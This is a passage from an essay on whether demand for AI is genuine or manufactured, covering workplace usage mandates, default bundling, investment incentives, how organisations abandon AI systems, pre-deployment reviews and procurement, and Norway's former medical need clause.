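The study suggests that warnings alone won't reduce use much. Even if a parent believes the warning, their child still competes with classmates who use AI. A school can solve this because its rules cover the whole class, and it could choose an AI tutor that guides pupils through a problem without giving them the answer.

It also helps us interpret a much larger estimate of AI's value. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) found that American users would want an average of $124.50 to give up AI chatbots for a month, and calculated from this that users gain $172 billion a year. But the study asked people only about losing their own access, as the first TikTok question did. An office worker might demand $124 because colleagues who kept their chatbots would outperform her. The estimate therefore doesn't show whether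 users as a group are better off. The $124.50 average isn't typical of users either, since half would give up chatbots for about $11, while 12 per cent refused even $500.

#### Employers who require AI

Some people use AI because their employer sets a quota. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company in China that gave its staff an AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8 per cent tried it in the first month. The company then ordered about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month, and fined those who repeatedly fell short about 2 per cent of a month's pay.

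About 40 per cent of the staff used the assistant for the first time in the next two months. But many were only filling a quota. Twelve per cent of users submitted exactly 200 queries, activity jumped as the monthly deadline approached, and 31 per cent of the queries were repeated or had nothing to do with work.

Three months later the company cut the target to 100. Some branches told their staff at once, while others waited months or never told them, which let the researchers compare the branches. The lower target reduced use by 29 queries per employee per month, or about 30 per cent, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 per cent of the fall. Useful queries hardly changed, and sales staff sold 7 per cent more. Counting queries would therefore have greatly overestimated demand.

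The mandate was useful because it got people to try a tool that some kept using for real work. CUHK Business School describes a similar result at a Chinese online education company, where sales staff kept using an AI tool after a temporary requirement ended. A short mandate can reveal genuine demand among people who were reluctant to learn something new.

Other employers tie careers to AI use. The consulting firm Accenture has told senior staff that they must show "regular adoption" of AI tools to be promoted, according to Radical Compliance's *The Many Risks of Mandating Employee AI Usage* (2026). In a survey of 1,000 American workers by the analytics firm Visier, 48 per cent admitted exaggerating their AI use or expertise, as ITPro's *Faking it* reports. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports another survey in which 52 per cent of respondents had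 used AI for work they thought they could do faster without it, though they may have misjudged how long the work would have taken.

Pressure from above doesn't fully explain AI use, because many workers adopt it before their employers do. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) surveyed public employees in four regions. In Europe, 65 per cent used generative AI but only 19 per cent said their organisation had adopted it, so few of the remaining users can have been following orders. In the private sector, however, Fortune (2026) reported a survey of 14 countries in which more than 54 per cent of workers had avoided their company's AI tools in the past month and done the work by hand. Workers seem to want AI for some tasks and resent it for others, so total AI use is weak evidence of which systems they need.

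#### AI that arrives by default

A customer can also end up with an AI system without choosing it. *Context Collapse* (2026) notes that vendors have made "significant pushes" to include generative AI in the software that companies already use, so an office that renews its subscription gets the AI as well.

Microsoft raised the price of its household Microsoft 365 subscriptions, which include Word and Excel, when it added its Copilot assistant to them. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued the company, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million Australians by not telling them that they could keep their old plan, without Copilot, at the old price. Customers saw that option only if they began to cancel. Microsoft later apologised and offered refunds.

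A subscriber who paid the higher price and never opened Copilot added as much to Microsoft's revenue as one who wanted it. If Microsoft then cited its subscription revenue as proof of demand for AI, that revenue would include money from people who had merely not objected.

### Funding

#### What private investors look for

A venture capital fund buys stakes in young companies and expects most of them to fail. If it puts equal sums into 20 companies and 19 collapse, the last one has to return 20 times what the fund invested in it for the fund to break even. Fund managers therefore look for products that could sell to nearly everyone. Software that helps rural clinics find tuberculosis might earn a modest profit for decades and still be too small to interest them.

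General-purpose AI suits these investors well. Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May 2026, then went public in November with the largest share offering in history. The final total was 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price, bringing the total to about $119.5 billion. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders and the rest to the company, before fees.

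The seven buyers all sell chips or cloud computing. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026), Google and Nvidia each put in $10 billion, and Anthropic plans to spend part of its money on computing. A chip maker therefore has a reason to invest that a pension fund doesn't, because Anthropic may spend some of the investment on its chips. If the chip maker's gross profit is 70 cents per dollar of sales and Anthropic spends half of a $10 billion investment on its chips, the chip maker makes $3.5 billion in gross profit and still owns its Anthropic shares. It gains this way only if Anthropic wouldn't have bought the chips otherwise. This gives chip makers an extra reason to finance systems that use enormous amounts of computing power, but it hardly applies to a program that runs on a laptop.

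They also have the money. In November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua. Wherever local voters allow new data centres, the companies that build them need products that use their capacity, and a chatbot that answers billions of questions uses far more than a tool for a few thousand specialists. The five companies with more than $3 trillion of future commitments will face this pressure for decades.

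Fear of falling behind affects investors as well as parents. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that firms may build data centres because their rivals are building them, even when they don't expect a profit. Their experiments didn't test this extension of their theory.

#### Public money

Governments have other aims, such as security and independence from foreign suppliers, but they often support the same kinds of system. In 2022 the US Congress set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is less than 0.2 per cent of what Anthropic's investors paid in November, so military contracts probably have little influence on whether frontier models exist. Government contracts matter much more to companies that make drones or surveillance systems, whose main customer may be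 an army or police force.

Calling a project "AI" can also help it win public funding. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, quotes a 2022 report on German public administration, which found that officials often applied the term to projects that used conventional software. Rehak thinks the word signals modernity. An agency that wants money for a better database may therefore have to ask for an AI system.

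#### Whether too much effort goes into automation

In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and Pascual Restrepo argue that the market produces too much AI that takes over workers' existing tasks and too little that gives them new ones. A teacher could use AI to work out which explanation suits each pupil, for example, which would give the teacher more to do. Both kinds can raise productivity, but new tasks increase the demand for workers, while automation reduces it unless the savings are large enough to create other jobs.

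The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo worry most about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace workers but barely improve productivity. Automated phone menus are an example.

One reason companies automate too much, on this view, is tax. In a separate paper, Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated that American taxes on labour were at least 25 per cent, while those on equipment and software had fallen to about 5 per cent. The effect is easy to see with invented numbers:

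- An hour of a clerk's work costs the employer $40, of which the clerk gets $30 and the government $10.
- A machine could do the same work for $34, plus $2 in tax.
- The employer saves $4 by buying the machine.
- Society has spent $34 to replace an hour that the clerk would have sold for $30, so it is $4 worse off.

Acemoglu and Restrepo give other reasons. The largest technology companies have business models built around automation, and they influence what young researchers want to work on. Government support for research that might have explored other directions has also declined.

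The tax argument is convincing, but it concerns how employers use AI more than which models companies train. A hospital can use the same model to dismiss its medical secretaries or to help its nurses diagnose patients. So far, employers seem to be doing some of each. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that in Denmark, most employers in the occupations most exposed to AI had adopted chatbots, workers reported benefits, and new AI-related tasks had appeared. The worry about "so-so" technologies also becomes less important as AI improves, because a system that does a job much better or more cheaply makes society richer. But such a system may also make job losses more serious.

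#### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can also win because it suits the available computers and software, even if other ideas are better. Her main example is neural networks, the basis of today's AI. Researchers had worked out the essential methods by the 1980s, but ordinary processors, which do calculations mostly one after another, ran them too slowly to be useful. Graphics chips, developed for video games, solved this problem because they do many simple calculations at once, as neural networks require. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, researchers did the same job with two ordinary processor cores and four graphics chips.

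For decades, people could reasonably have concluded that neural networks were a bad idea. Some approach that looks hopeless now may also be a good one, and it would be harder to revive than neural networks were, because chip makers now design their products around the calculations that current models need. A researcher whose idea needs a different chip would have to persuade somebody to spend tens of millions of dollars on one before anyone knew whether the idea worked.

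Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, see a similar narrowing in products. They argue that chatbots became the standard form of AI because of choices companies made, and that alternatives become harder to reach as money and skilled people gather around chatbots. They would like more specialised tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But Google's own AI laboratory built AlphaFold, so the problem should not be overstated. A company rich from general products can afford some specialised ones, though the company decides which ones to build.

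#### What universities can study

Universities could explore what companies neglect, but many of their researchers have left for industry or depend on company resources. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021.

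An academic who can't train a large model has to study those that companies make available, on the companies' terms. This mostly affects research that needs scale. Universities can still download open-weight models, train small ones cheaply by distillation, or run experiments like those Bursztyn's teams ran. But they would struggle to show that a completely different approach would have worked with a billion dollars of funding.

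### Habit

#### How the chatbot became normal

A technology is normalised when people come to treat it as ordinary and its absence as abnormal. General-purpose chatbots have gone through most of this process in four years.

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist, was a curiosity, though it disturbed him how readily users believed that it understood them. ChatGPT was also a novelty when OpenAI released it in November 2022. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* reports that about a year later, 22 per cent of public sector workers in Britain were using generative AI. But many people weren't attached to it yet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in December 2024 the typical American user would have accepted 52 cents to give up chatbots for a month. That amount rose to about $3 in July 2025 and $11 in March 2026.

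Other people's expectations changed as well, and people who don't use AI may have to explain why. More than half of the South African public employees who used generative AI said it had increased what others expected of them at work. Computing students who would rather not use AI feel pressure to do so, according to *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a survey that Fortune cites, half of Americans thought that managing money without AI would soon feel outdated.

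The rise from 52 cents to $11 has at least two causes that the surveys can't separate. Chatbots became much better, and going without one became more awkward.

Habit can also turn a want into a need by removing the alternatives. If a bank closes its telephone line because most customers use the chatbot, it makes the remaining customers need the chatbot. Ghosh and colleagues similarly worry that junior staff who no longer write first drafts may never learn to do without the system that writes them. This is plausible, but there is still little long-term evidence on skills because hardly anyone has used these systems for more than four years.

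#### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem facing anyone who wants to guide a technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time people know, they have built their lives, businesses and other technologies around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

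One of his examples is leaded petrol, which oil companies began selling in the 1920s. Car makers designed engines that relied on it. Algeria, the last country to stop selling it for cars, did so in 2021.

AI in schools is following the same pattern, but much faster. In 2022 a school could easily have kept chatbots out of homework, but had no evidence that it should. Researchers now have some evidence that unrestricted use can harm learning. When Bursztyn's team told parents about this evidence in 2025, about 93 per cent of the parents' teenagers had already encountered AI tools.

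Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply when they turn out to be wrong, rather than relying on better forecasts, because people are bad at predicting the effects of technology. By that standard, a school that rents an AI tutor by the month has made a better choice than one that signs a ten-year contract and sells its textbooks. A data centre lease that runs into the 2050s is also a poor choice.

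The dilemma is not absolute. There is usually a period when people know enough about a technology to test it and it is still easy to change, although for chatbots this period may have lasted only a year or two. Entrenched technologies can also be abandoned, as leaded petrol was, but that took nearly a century.

Delay can also entrench a poor way of using AI. *The partial adoption trap* (2026) presents a mathematical model of health workers deciding whether to adopt AI fully. Workers get the full benefit only if enough colleagues also adopt it fully, so each may reasonably adopt it only in part, leaving the whole hospital stuck at partial adoption. In the model, full adoption becomes permanently easier once enough people have done it, even if they later stop. A strong push could therefore help a hospital move past partial adoption, but the same mechanism would also make a harmful system harder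 to remove.

### The case for letting the market choose

Supporters of the present arrangement can point out that investors are mostly following real use. Anthropic's revenue grew by 1,300 per cent to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, with an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). Mandates and defaults inflate some of this revenue, but businesses don't usually keep paying for something that never helps. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of employees in American organisations that have adopted AI say it has improved their productivity, though only 14 per cent strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done.

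Falling prices also spread the benefits. According to Stanford HAI's 2025 index, the price of using a model as good as the original ChatGPT's fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (fragments of words) between November 2022 and October 2024. Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots. Among public employees, 71 per cent of frontline workers use generative AI, compared with 64 per cent of others. A system that starts as an expensive tool for software engineers can thus reach a village nurse within a few years without a committee planning it.

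Public funders choose badly as well. In 1982 Japan's government began its Fifth Generation project, which spent more than $400 million over a decade on special computers for AI based on logical rules. The project produced some good research, but ordinary computers soon outperformed its machines, and the field moved to other approaches. A committee choosing the AI systems a society needs could easily make a similar mistake. Private investors who choose badly mostly lose their own money and can change course quickly. Technology shares had fallen by more than 11 per cent in the six weeks before Anthropic's offering.

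These are good reasons to leave most products to the market. But they don't resolve the problem Bursztyn found, because in a trap, a product that makes its users worse off would still sell well and be used heavily. A small number of chip makers, cloud companies and fund managers also already decide where much of the money goes, so the choice isn't simply between dispersed private judgement and a committee.

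### How to tell manufactured demand from genuine demand

Jeff de Kleijn and Antoine Fourmont-Fingal ask in Stanford Social Innovation Review whether products such as Excel, WhatsApp and Google Maps succeeded because they are better or because somebody imposed them. The experiment with students has largely answered this question for map apps, though people often treat it as a matter of opinion. The students wanted the apps even when nobody else would have them. Researchers could settle many disputes about AI products in a similar way.

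| What to do | Sign of genuine demand | Sign of manufactured demand |
|---|---|---|
| Ask users to price a world where everybody loses the product | They want money, as with map apps | They would pay for it, as with TikTok |
| Relax an employer's usage target | Work-related use holds steady | Use falls along with the target |
| Start half of customers with the feature on and half with it off | Most people in both groups end up using it | Most people keep whatever they started with |
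| Offer the tool without promoting it | Staff adopt it before their employer does | Staff avoid it |
| Measure the work as well as the use | Results improve | Use rises and results don't |

Demand for a single product can be partly genuine and partly artificial. At the medical-device company, useful queries continued after the target was lowered, so some of the demand was genuine, but the company had created the rest itself.

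A test of defaults needs one group of customers who start with the AI feature on and another who start with it off. Suppose 80 per cent of the first group keep it on, but only 10 per cent of the second group turn it on. The company could truthfully cite the first figure to show that customers like the feature, and a critic could as truthfully cite the second to show that most don't bother with it. Together, the two groups show that about 10 per cent of customers want the feature, 20 per cent don't, and 70 per cent accept whatever the company chooses.

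The most informative test is to ask people to imagine that everybody loses a product, but the timing matters. Someone who has arranged their work around a chatbot for three years will want a lot of money to lose it, even if they would have been as well off had it never existed. Researchers should therefore ask early and repeat the question as use spreads. For a product such as a companion chatbot for children, they would have to ask before most families had one, and include families without one. In the TikTok experiment, students who didn't use the app, and so don't appear in sales figures, were willing to pay even more than its users to be rid of it.

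## How organisations decide not to build or to stop

A company can learn that hardly anyone wants its product and still carry on, because work stops only when someone with the authority to stop it decides to. Deciding not to build a proposed system is called non-development, and deciding to stop building or using a system is called abandonment. Most of these decisions probably go unnoticed, because a company that drops an idea usually doesn't announce it.

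### Why organisations drop AI systems

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build*, tried to find out why organisations make these decisions. They read academic papers, journalism and industry reports, and sorted the reasons into six categories:

- ethical concerns, such as discrimination or loss of privacy
- feedback from stakeholders, including protests by employees and the public
- problems during development, such as too little data or a model that performs badly
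- legal and regulatory concerns
- limited resources, such as money, computing power or expertise
- organisational dynamics, such as changing priorities or a leader who won't back the project

Of the 2,109 entries in a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, 91 described a system that an organisation had abandoned. Organisations dropped 85 per cent of these systems after deploying them, and ethical concerns contributed to the decision in 81 of the 91 cases.

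By contrast, in their survey of 28 people who work on AI systems, respondents described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that went ahead although the respondent thought they should have stopped. Of these 17 cases, 14 involved problems during development, nine involved limited resources, nine involved organisational dynamics and only three involved ethical concerns.

Neither source shows how often organisations abandon AI systems or when they usually do so. A system normally enters an incident repository because it has caused public trouble, so a project that a team scrapped for lack of data would rarely appear there. The 85 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that organisations usually stop late. The survey is tiny, and its respondents were volunteers recruited through professional networks. Still, the gap on ethical concerns is too large to be due to chance.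 The most likely explanation is that organisations mostly stop for practical reasons in private and for ethical reasons once outsiders complain.

An organisation may also have reasons for stopping that it doesn't give. Critics objected that Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, spread misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. Chappidi and Singh suggest that people who want to stop a harmful system could emphasise the possible cost of lawsuits or regulatory investigations. This may work, but an organisation that stops to save money has a reason to start again when it has more money. Several survey respondents expected their organisations to return to abandoned projects, for example when staff had more time.

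Some teams could have stopped earlier than they did. One team wanted to identify high-risk labour operations but gave up while still defining the problem, because it couldn't reliably establish which operations were offenders. Two other teams also lacked reliable correct answers for their models to learn from, but they gave up only after they had started training. Most respondents said their organisation had no particular process for deciding whether to build.

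### How campaigns end a system

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against AI and simpler algorithms, 24 of which led to abandonment. It describes six stages, which can overlap or repeat. People discover the system or the harm it does, diagnose the problem, and publicise it. The system's owner and critics then argue, and somebody decides whether to repair the system or drop it. In the last stage, called "death", the owner has to manage without the system, and people it harmed may seek compensation.

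Publicity can prompt a decision quickly. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted the risk of child maltreatment. Two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about the tool, the department decided to stop.

Most of the abandoned systems ended because their owners chose to drop them. Court cases to force unwilling owners to stop took years. In one Idaho case, lawyers for people on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts. Consumer products such as chatbots were abandoned faster, partly because their users knew they existed. People whose benefits depend on an algorithm may never have heard of it, and officials may have no other process ready. When a court ruled against an algorithm that allocated home care in Arkansas, the state had to rush to replace it.

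Missouri published its plans for a home care algorithm before using it, so legal aid groups, researchers and nurses could estimate how it would affect 1,200 patients. Johnson and colleagues found that some organisations that announced their plans early dropped them before the systems could do harm.

Abandonment is often only local or temporary. A month after Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicted where crimes would happen, the company changed its name to Geolitica. It had contracts with dozens of other cities, and another company later bought some of its technology. Chappidi and Singh left many cases out of their count because the system had come back. Malta, for example, stopped a video surveillance programme but years later appointed a new board to oversee it.

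### Reviews that start with whether to build

An organisation can decide against a project without waiting for a campaign. Several kinds of review require people to consider whether a project should go ahead before they commit to it. These reviews differ most in who makes the judgement.

#### The Situate AI Guidebook

For *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) worked for eight months with 32 people from four American public agencies and three community groups. They produced 132 questions about a proposed system's goals, its social and legal effects, its data, and how the agency would run it. A facilitator chooses the topics, invites staff to discuss them, and writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it and the main arguments against it. The agency should then publish the report for comment.

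One of the developers they interviewed described a project that such a discussion might have stopped. Leaders wanted a model that would find fraud among people nobody suspected, and the developers tried to talk them out of it because it would raise too many false alarms. As an invented example, suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 claimants are cheating, and the model flags 90 per cent of the cheats and 5 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 900 cheats and 4,950 honest people, so about 85 per cent of the people flagged would be honest. A team can do this calculation in an afternoon, before building anything.

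The group doesn't have to agree, because the people who helped design the process thought requiring agreement would be impractical. Leaders can ignore its recommendation. When the guidebook came out, the agencies were still planning to try it, so there was no evidence that it had stopped a project. The guidebook is meant for an agency's own staff, and involving the public takes other methods, such as citizens' panels.

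#### The Dutch assessment

In 2021, Utrecht University developed IAMA, a human rights assessment for algorithms, for the Dutch interior ministry. A team with legal, ethical and technical expertise discusses why the organisation wants the algorithm, what data it would use and how people would use its results. The team then considers how the algorithm would affect fundamental rights. Data School's *Algoritmes in actie* (2025) explains that the assessment doesn't supply a ready-made answer, and that the team then decides whether to continue and on what conditions.

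Fifteen government organisations piloted the Dutch Impact Assessment for Human Rights and Algorithms (IAMA), according to Privacy-Web's *IAMA nuttig hulpmiddel voor gesprek over mensenrechten*. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) reported that participants valued the discussions but found the process slow at times and struggled to involve everybody they needed. The consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners later judged how well the answers to 570 questions in ten completed assessments matched the questions. That is a useful check on the paperwork, but it can't show whether anybody made a better decision. There does not seem to be a well-documented case of the assessment stopping a project. Its second version, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (2026), also helps organisations meet a duty under the EU AI Act.

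#### The Canadian assessment

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into use. The assessment is an online questionnaire in which departments have to say whether they considered non-automated alternatives and what would happen if they didn't deploy the system.

The answers produce a score, which puts the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside review and human involvement in decisions, and a system at the top level needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Strong safeguards lower the score, so a system that only just reaches the top level can drop to the one below. No system is forbidden because of its score, although ministers could refuse to approve one. There also seems to be no well-known case of the assessment stopping a project.

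#### Staged review in the SPICE experiment

The clearest example of a review halting work comes from climate research. In 2010 British scientists began SPICE, a project to study whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. They wanted to test the equipment by pumping water through a hose to a balloon a kilometre above the ground. The water was harmless, but opponents worried about what the test might lead to.

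The research council funding SPICE introduced a "stage gate", a point that the project could not pass without a review. The scientists had to satisfy an outside panel on five matters:

1. The test was safe.
2. It complied with regulations.
3. They had explained its purpose clearly.
4. They had thought about how people might use the technology and what effects it could have.
5. They had ways to find out what the public and other interested groups thought.

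In 2011 the panel accepted their answers on safety and regulation but wanted more work on the other three. The council postponed the test, and in 2012 the scientists cancelled it, though they continued their laboratory and computer work. They cited the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application that raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The review delayed the test and gave people time to notice other problems, but didn't cancel it by itself.

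| Review | Who answers | What can trigger a stop | Has it stopped a project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situate AI Guidebook | Agency staff in different roles | A recommendation that leaders accept | No evidence yet |
| Dutch assessment | Project team with legal, ethical and technical staff | The team's own conclusion | No well-documented case |
| Canadian assessment | The department proposing the system | Refusal of approval at the top level | No well-known case |
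| SPICE stage gate | The scientists, with outsiders judging | An unmet criterion | It delayed a test that the team later cancelled |

People outside the SPICE project judged its answers, and a funder could withhold permission until those people were satisfied. This was an advantage, and it would be easy to copy. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside reviewers examine every stage of an AI system, from its purpose to its monitoring, to prevent conflicts of interest. However, the proposal is mainly meant to help organisations improve their systems, and a reviewer looking for improvements may not consider whether a system should exist.

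### Why the review often comes after the decision

Many organisations review a system after they have decided to have it. Kawakami and colleagues point out that most toolkits for responsible AI take that decision for granted. By the time a team starts the review, it may have spent months on the project and promised results, so it has a strong incentive to find that any problem can be fixed.

#### Sponsors

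An AI project usually needs a senior supporter, who rarely wants a review to end it. One of Chappidi and Singh's respondents warned a client that a system for extracting details from leases might invent information, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

The people who would use a system often have little influence. Kawakami interviewed 16 people at three American public agencies for *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (2024). Managers said they had involved frontline staff, but this mostly meant asking them to test an existing tool. One frontline worker said colleagues ran the tool without really evaluating it, perhaps because they were short of time or afraid of insulting its developers.

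#### Vendors

Governments buy much of their AI. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities, five of which couldn't develop AI themselves. Sales representatives taught many of these employees what AI could do, and often left out basic facts about a product unless somebody asked. Cities also had to sign a contract before they could use paid systems, so they found some faults only after signing.

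Kawakami heard about a city that used software to score the condition of its roads. A council member noticed that the scores favoured wealthy neighbourhoods, but the vendor refused to explain them because the method was proprietary. Officials could demand more openness in the contract, but they feared that a vendor would then sell to somebody else. Vendors also add AI to software that a city already uses, sometimes without telling the city, which then has made no decision that anyone could review.

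#### Purchases that skip review

For a large purchase, a city normally describes what it wants, invites proposals, scores them and negotiates a contract, and officials can raise objections at each step. Small purchases often skip these steps. In many cities an employee can buy anything below a certain price with a government card, and free tools may need no approval.

The rule makes sense for pencils, because buying the wrong ones does little harm, but it works badly for AI, because a tool's price is a poor guide to its danger. One city employee used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent and could have revealed residents' information to its vendor.

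Gifts can also avoid scrutiny. The data company Palantir gave New Orleans predictive policing software for free. The city didn't treat gifts like purchases, so important officials and council members didn't know about the partnership, according to Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government*.

A city can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated, often without changing the terms. American states do something similar through an association of purchasing officials. In Fordham Law School's *What Happens to Democracy When AI Makes the Decisions?*, the researcher Kesari says that a few states negotiate and others sign much the same contract. Sometimes a single official handles the purchase. Sharing contracts saves work, but one weak review can then affect many places.

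### Refusing at the point of purchase

Buying is one of the best opportunities to refuse a system, because the buyer has not yet paid. Cities in the study by Johnson and colleagues had turned down AI systems, often because they were too expensive, and some employees had rejected systems after noticing warning signs.

Three of the seven cities had created a separate AI review that could also cover free and cheap tools. One built it into its online purchasing system, so staff were fairly confident of catching any AI product. Another city sent even donations through its central purchasing review. A toolkit from the research institute Data & Society (2026) links impact assessment to the phases of buying and using a system, including the early phase when a city is only asking vendors for information. Officials can then compare systems with residents' concerns before choosing one, while it is still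 very easy to say no.

One buyer's refusal has limited effect, as PredPol's history shows, but buyers can gain influence by making the same demands. Several cities in the study had adopted questions and contract terms from the GovAI Coalition, a group of local governments, including terms that require vendors to let them monitor a system's performance. Some officials also want vendors to share the legal liability. Arkansas paid a $460,000 settlement to three people whose care the algorithm had cut, and the algorithm's developer paid nothing.

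### When review stops useful tools

Some people who build AI for public agencies worry instead that one cautious person can block a good system. A manager told Kawakami that the agency had developed a tool for screening reports of child maltreatment but never deployed it. One director opposed the tool, believing it wouldn't have helped when child services investigated the director's own family. The manager thought it would have classed that family as very low risk. The manager also avoided lawyers because "they only consider the risks and not the benefits".

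The manager may be right about the tool, but led the team that developed AI at the agency and had an interest in its success. The agency could have learned more by running the tool on old cases, without affecting anyone, and comparing its scores with what happened to the families. That might not have answered every objection, since a researcher in the study doubted that algorithms should be used in such decisions at all.

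How strict a review should be depends partly on how many proposals are likely to be harmful. Suppose a fifth of proposed systems would do harm, and a review stops half of those and a tenth of the useful ones. Out of 100 proposals, it prevents ten harmful systems and loses eight useful ones. Leaving aside the cost of the review, it is worthwhile if a harmful system does at least 80 per cent as much damage as a useful one does good. If only one proposal in 20 is harmful, the same review prevents 2.5 harmful systems and loses 9.5 useful ones, so the damage would have to be nearly four times the good. A demanding review therefore makes sense for child protection, where a mistake can break up a family, and much less sense for a program that sorts an office's invoices.

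Agencies could also limit the harm from a mistaken refusal. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down the conditions under which they would reconsider an abandoned system. If a team rejects a tool because it has too little data, it can state how much would be enough, so that later teams know when to reconsider the tool.

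## Laws that ask whether a product is needed

When one organisation drops an AI system, its competitors can go on selling theirs, but a law can bind all of them. For about fifty years, Norwegian law let the authorities reject a safe and effective drug if they judged that the country didn't need it. Other governments have applied similar tests to hospitals and crops, so there is some evidence of what happens when officials decide what a society needs. Lawmakers have so far applied very few such tests to AI.

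### Norway's need clause for medicines

The United States tightened its drug laws in 1938, after a medicine killed more than 100 people. Norway acted earlier and was more worried about useless products. *Less Is More* (Hobæk and Lie, 2019) traces Norway's system to a 1928 law against what the drafters called a "flood of bogus drugs". In 1938, with hardly any debate, parliament added a rule that a drug also had to be needed, which took effect in 1941.

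Under Norway's Medical Need Clause, officials considered need first (Brooks and Geyer, 2016, *Whatever happened to the Norwegian Medical Need Clause?*). If existing drugs already did the job, they rejected the application without evaluating it further, which left them more time for the important drugs. Approval lasted only five years, after which the maker had to show again that the drug was needed. Doctors could apply for a special licence to prescribe an unapproved drug, and officials seldom refused. In 1977 they granted 16,000 of these licences, which accounted for 2.4 per cent of the country's spending on drugs.

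Between 1981 and 1983 Norwegian officials rejected about 40 per cent of drug applications, and lack of need played a part in 60 per cent of those rejections, or about a quarter of all applications. Norway had around 2,200 products on the market, compared with 7,000 to 25,000 in European countries outside the Nordic region. The gap in treatments available to patients was much smaller, since many of the missing products were extra brands of the same substance.

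The clause was strictest for antibiotics, which become less effective the more people use them. By 1971 Norway had approved three cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics that kill many kinds of bacteria. Over the following years officials rejected at least ten more, because they considered a new one needed only if it would be the best antibiotic for some situation. They often thought penicillin was better. Norway has historically had less antibiotic resistance than most countries, and the clause probably contributed to this. Cautious doctors and a state monopoly on drug wholesaling may also have helped.

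There is less evidence that the clause saved money. Norway abolished it at the start of 1994, and experts expected the number of products to reach 3,000 to 4,000 within a few years. Brooks and Geyer found steady growth but no such jump. The number of near-copies of existing drugs did rise. Drug prices fell over the next decade, and in 2011 Norway's drug spending was still less than half the average for rich countries. But the government changed its price controls at about the same time as it abolished the clause, so nobody can tell what the clause alone had achieved.

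The system was also secretive. The law never defined need, and the health director made sure no guideline did, so that officials could decide freely. Companies could complain, but they couldn't formally appeal a decision on its merits. One of Brooks and Geyer's interviewees called the system a "dictatorship". This secrecy made the clause easy to abolish. When Norway negotiated its entry into the European single market in the early 1990s, most doctors didn't know the clause was at risk, and some interviewees thought the government had given it up to protect its monopoly on selling alcohol.

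Norway's requirements for approving a drug are now identical to the EU's, according to the Norwegian government's *Marketing authorisation of medicinal products*. European regulators require evidence of quality, safety and efficacy, but not proof that a drug is better than existing ones. *The impact of level of documentation* (2024), a study of new drugs in Norway, reports that regulators have approved a growing number of drugs with limited knowledge of how they compare with the alternatives. Public health services still consider need when they decide which drugs to pay for, which protects taxpayers but doesn't take unneeded drugs off the market.

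### Certificates of need for American hospitals

In many American states, a company that wants to open a hospital or buy an expensive scanner must first persuade a state agency that the area needs it. New York passed the first of these certificate-of-need laws in 1964. In 1974 Congress pushed the other states to follow. It withdrew that pressure in the 1980s, but about 35 states still have some version.

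The original reasoning was sound because insurers and the government then paid hospitals whatever their services cost, so a hospital that built too many beds could fill them and pass on the bill. But since the 1980s, the government has mostly paid a fixed price for each kind of case, which gives hospitals much less reason to overbuild.

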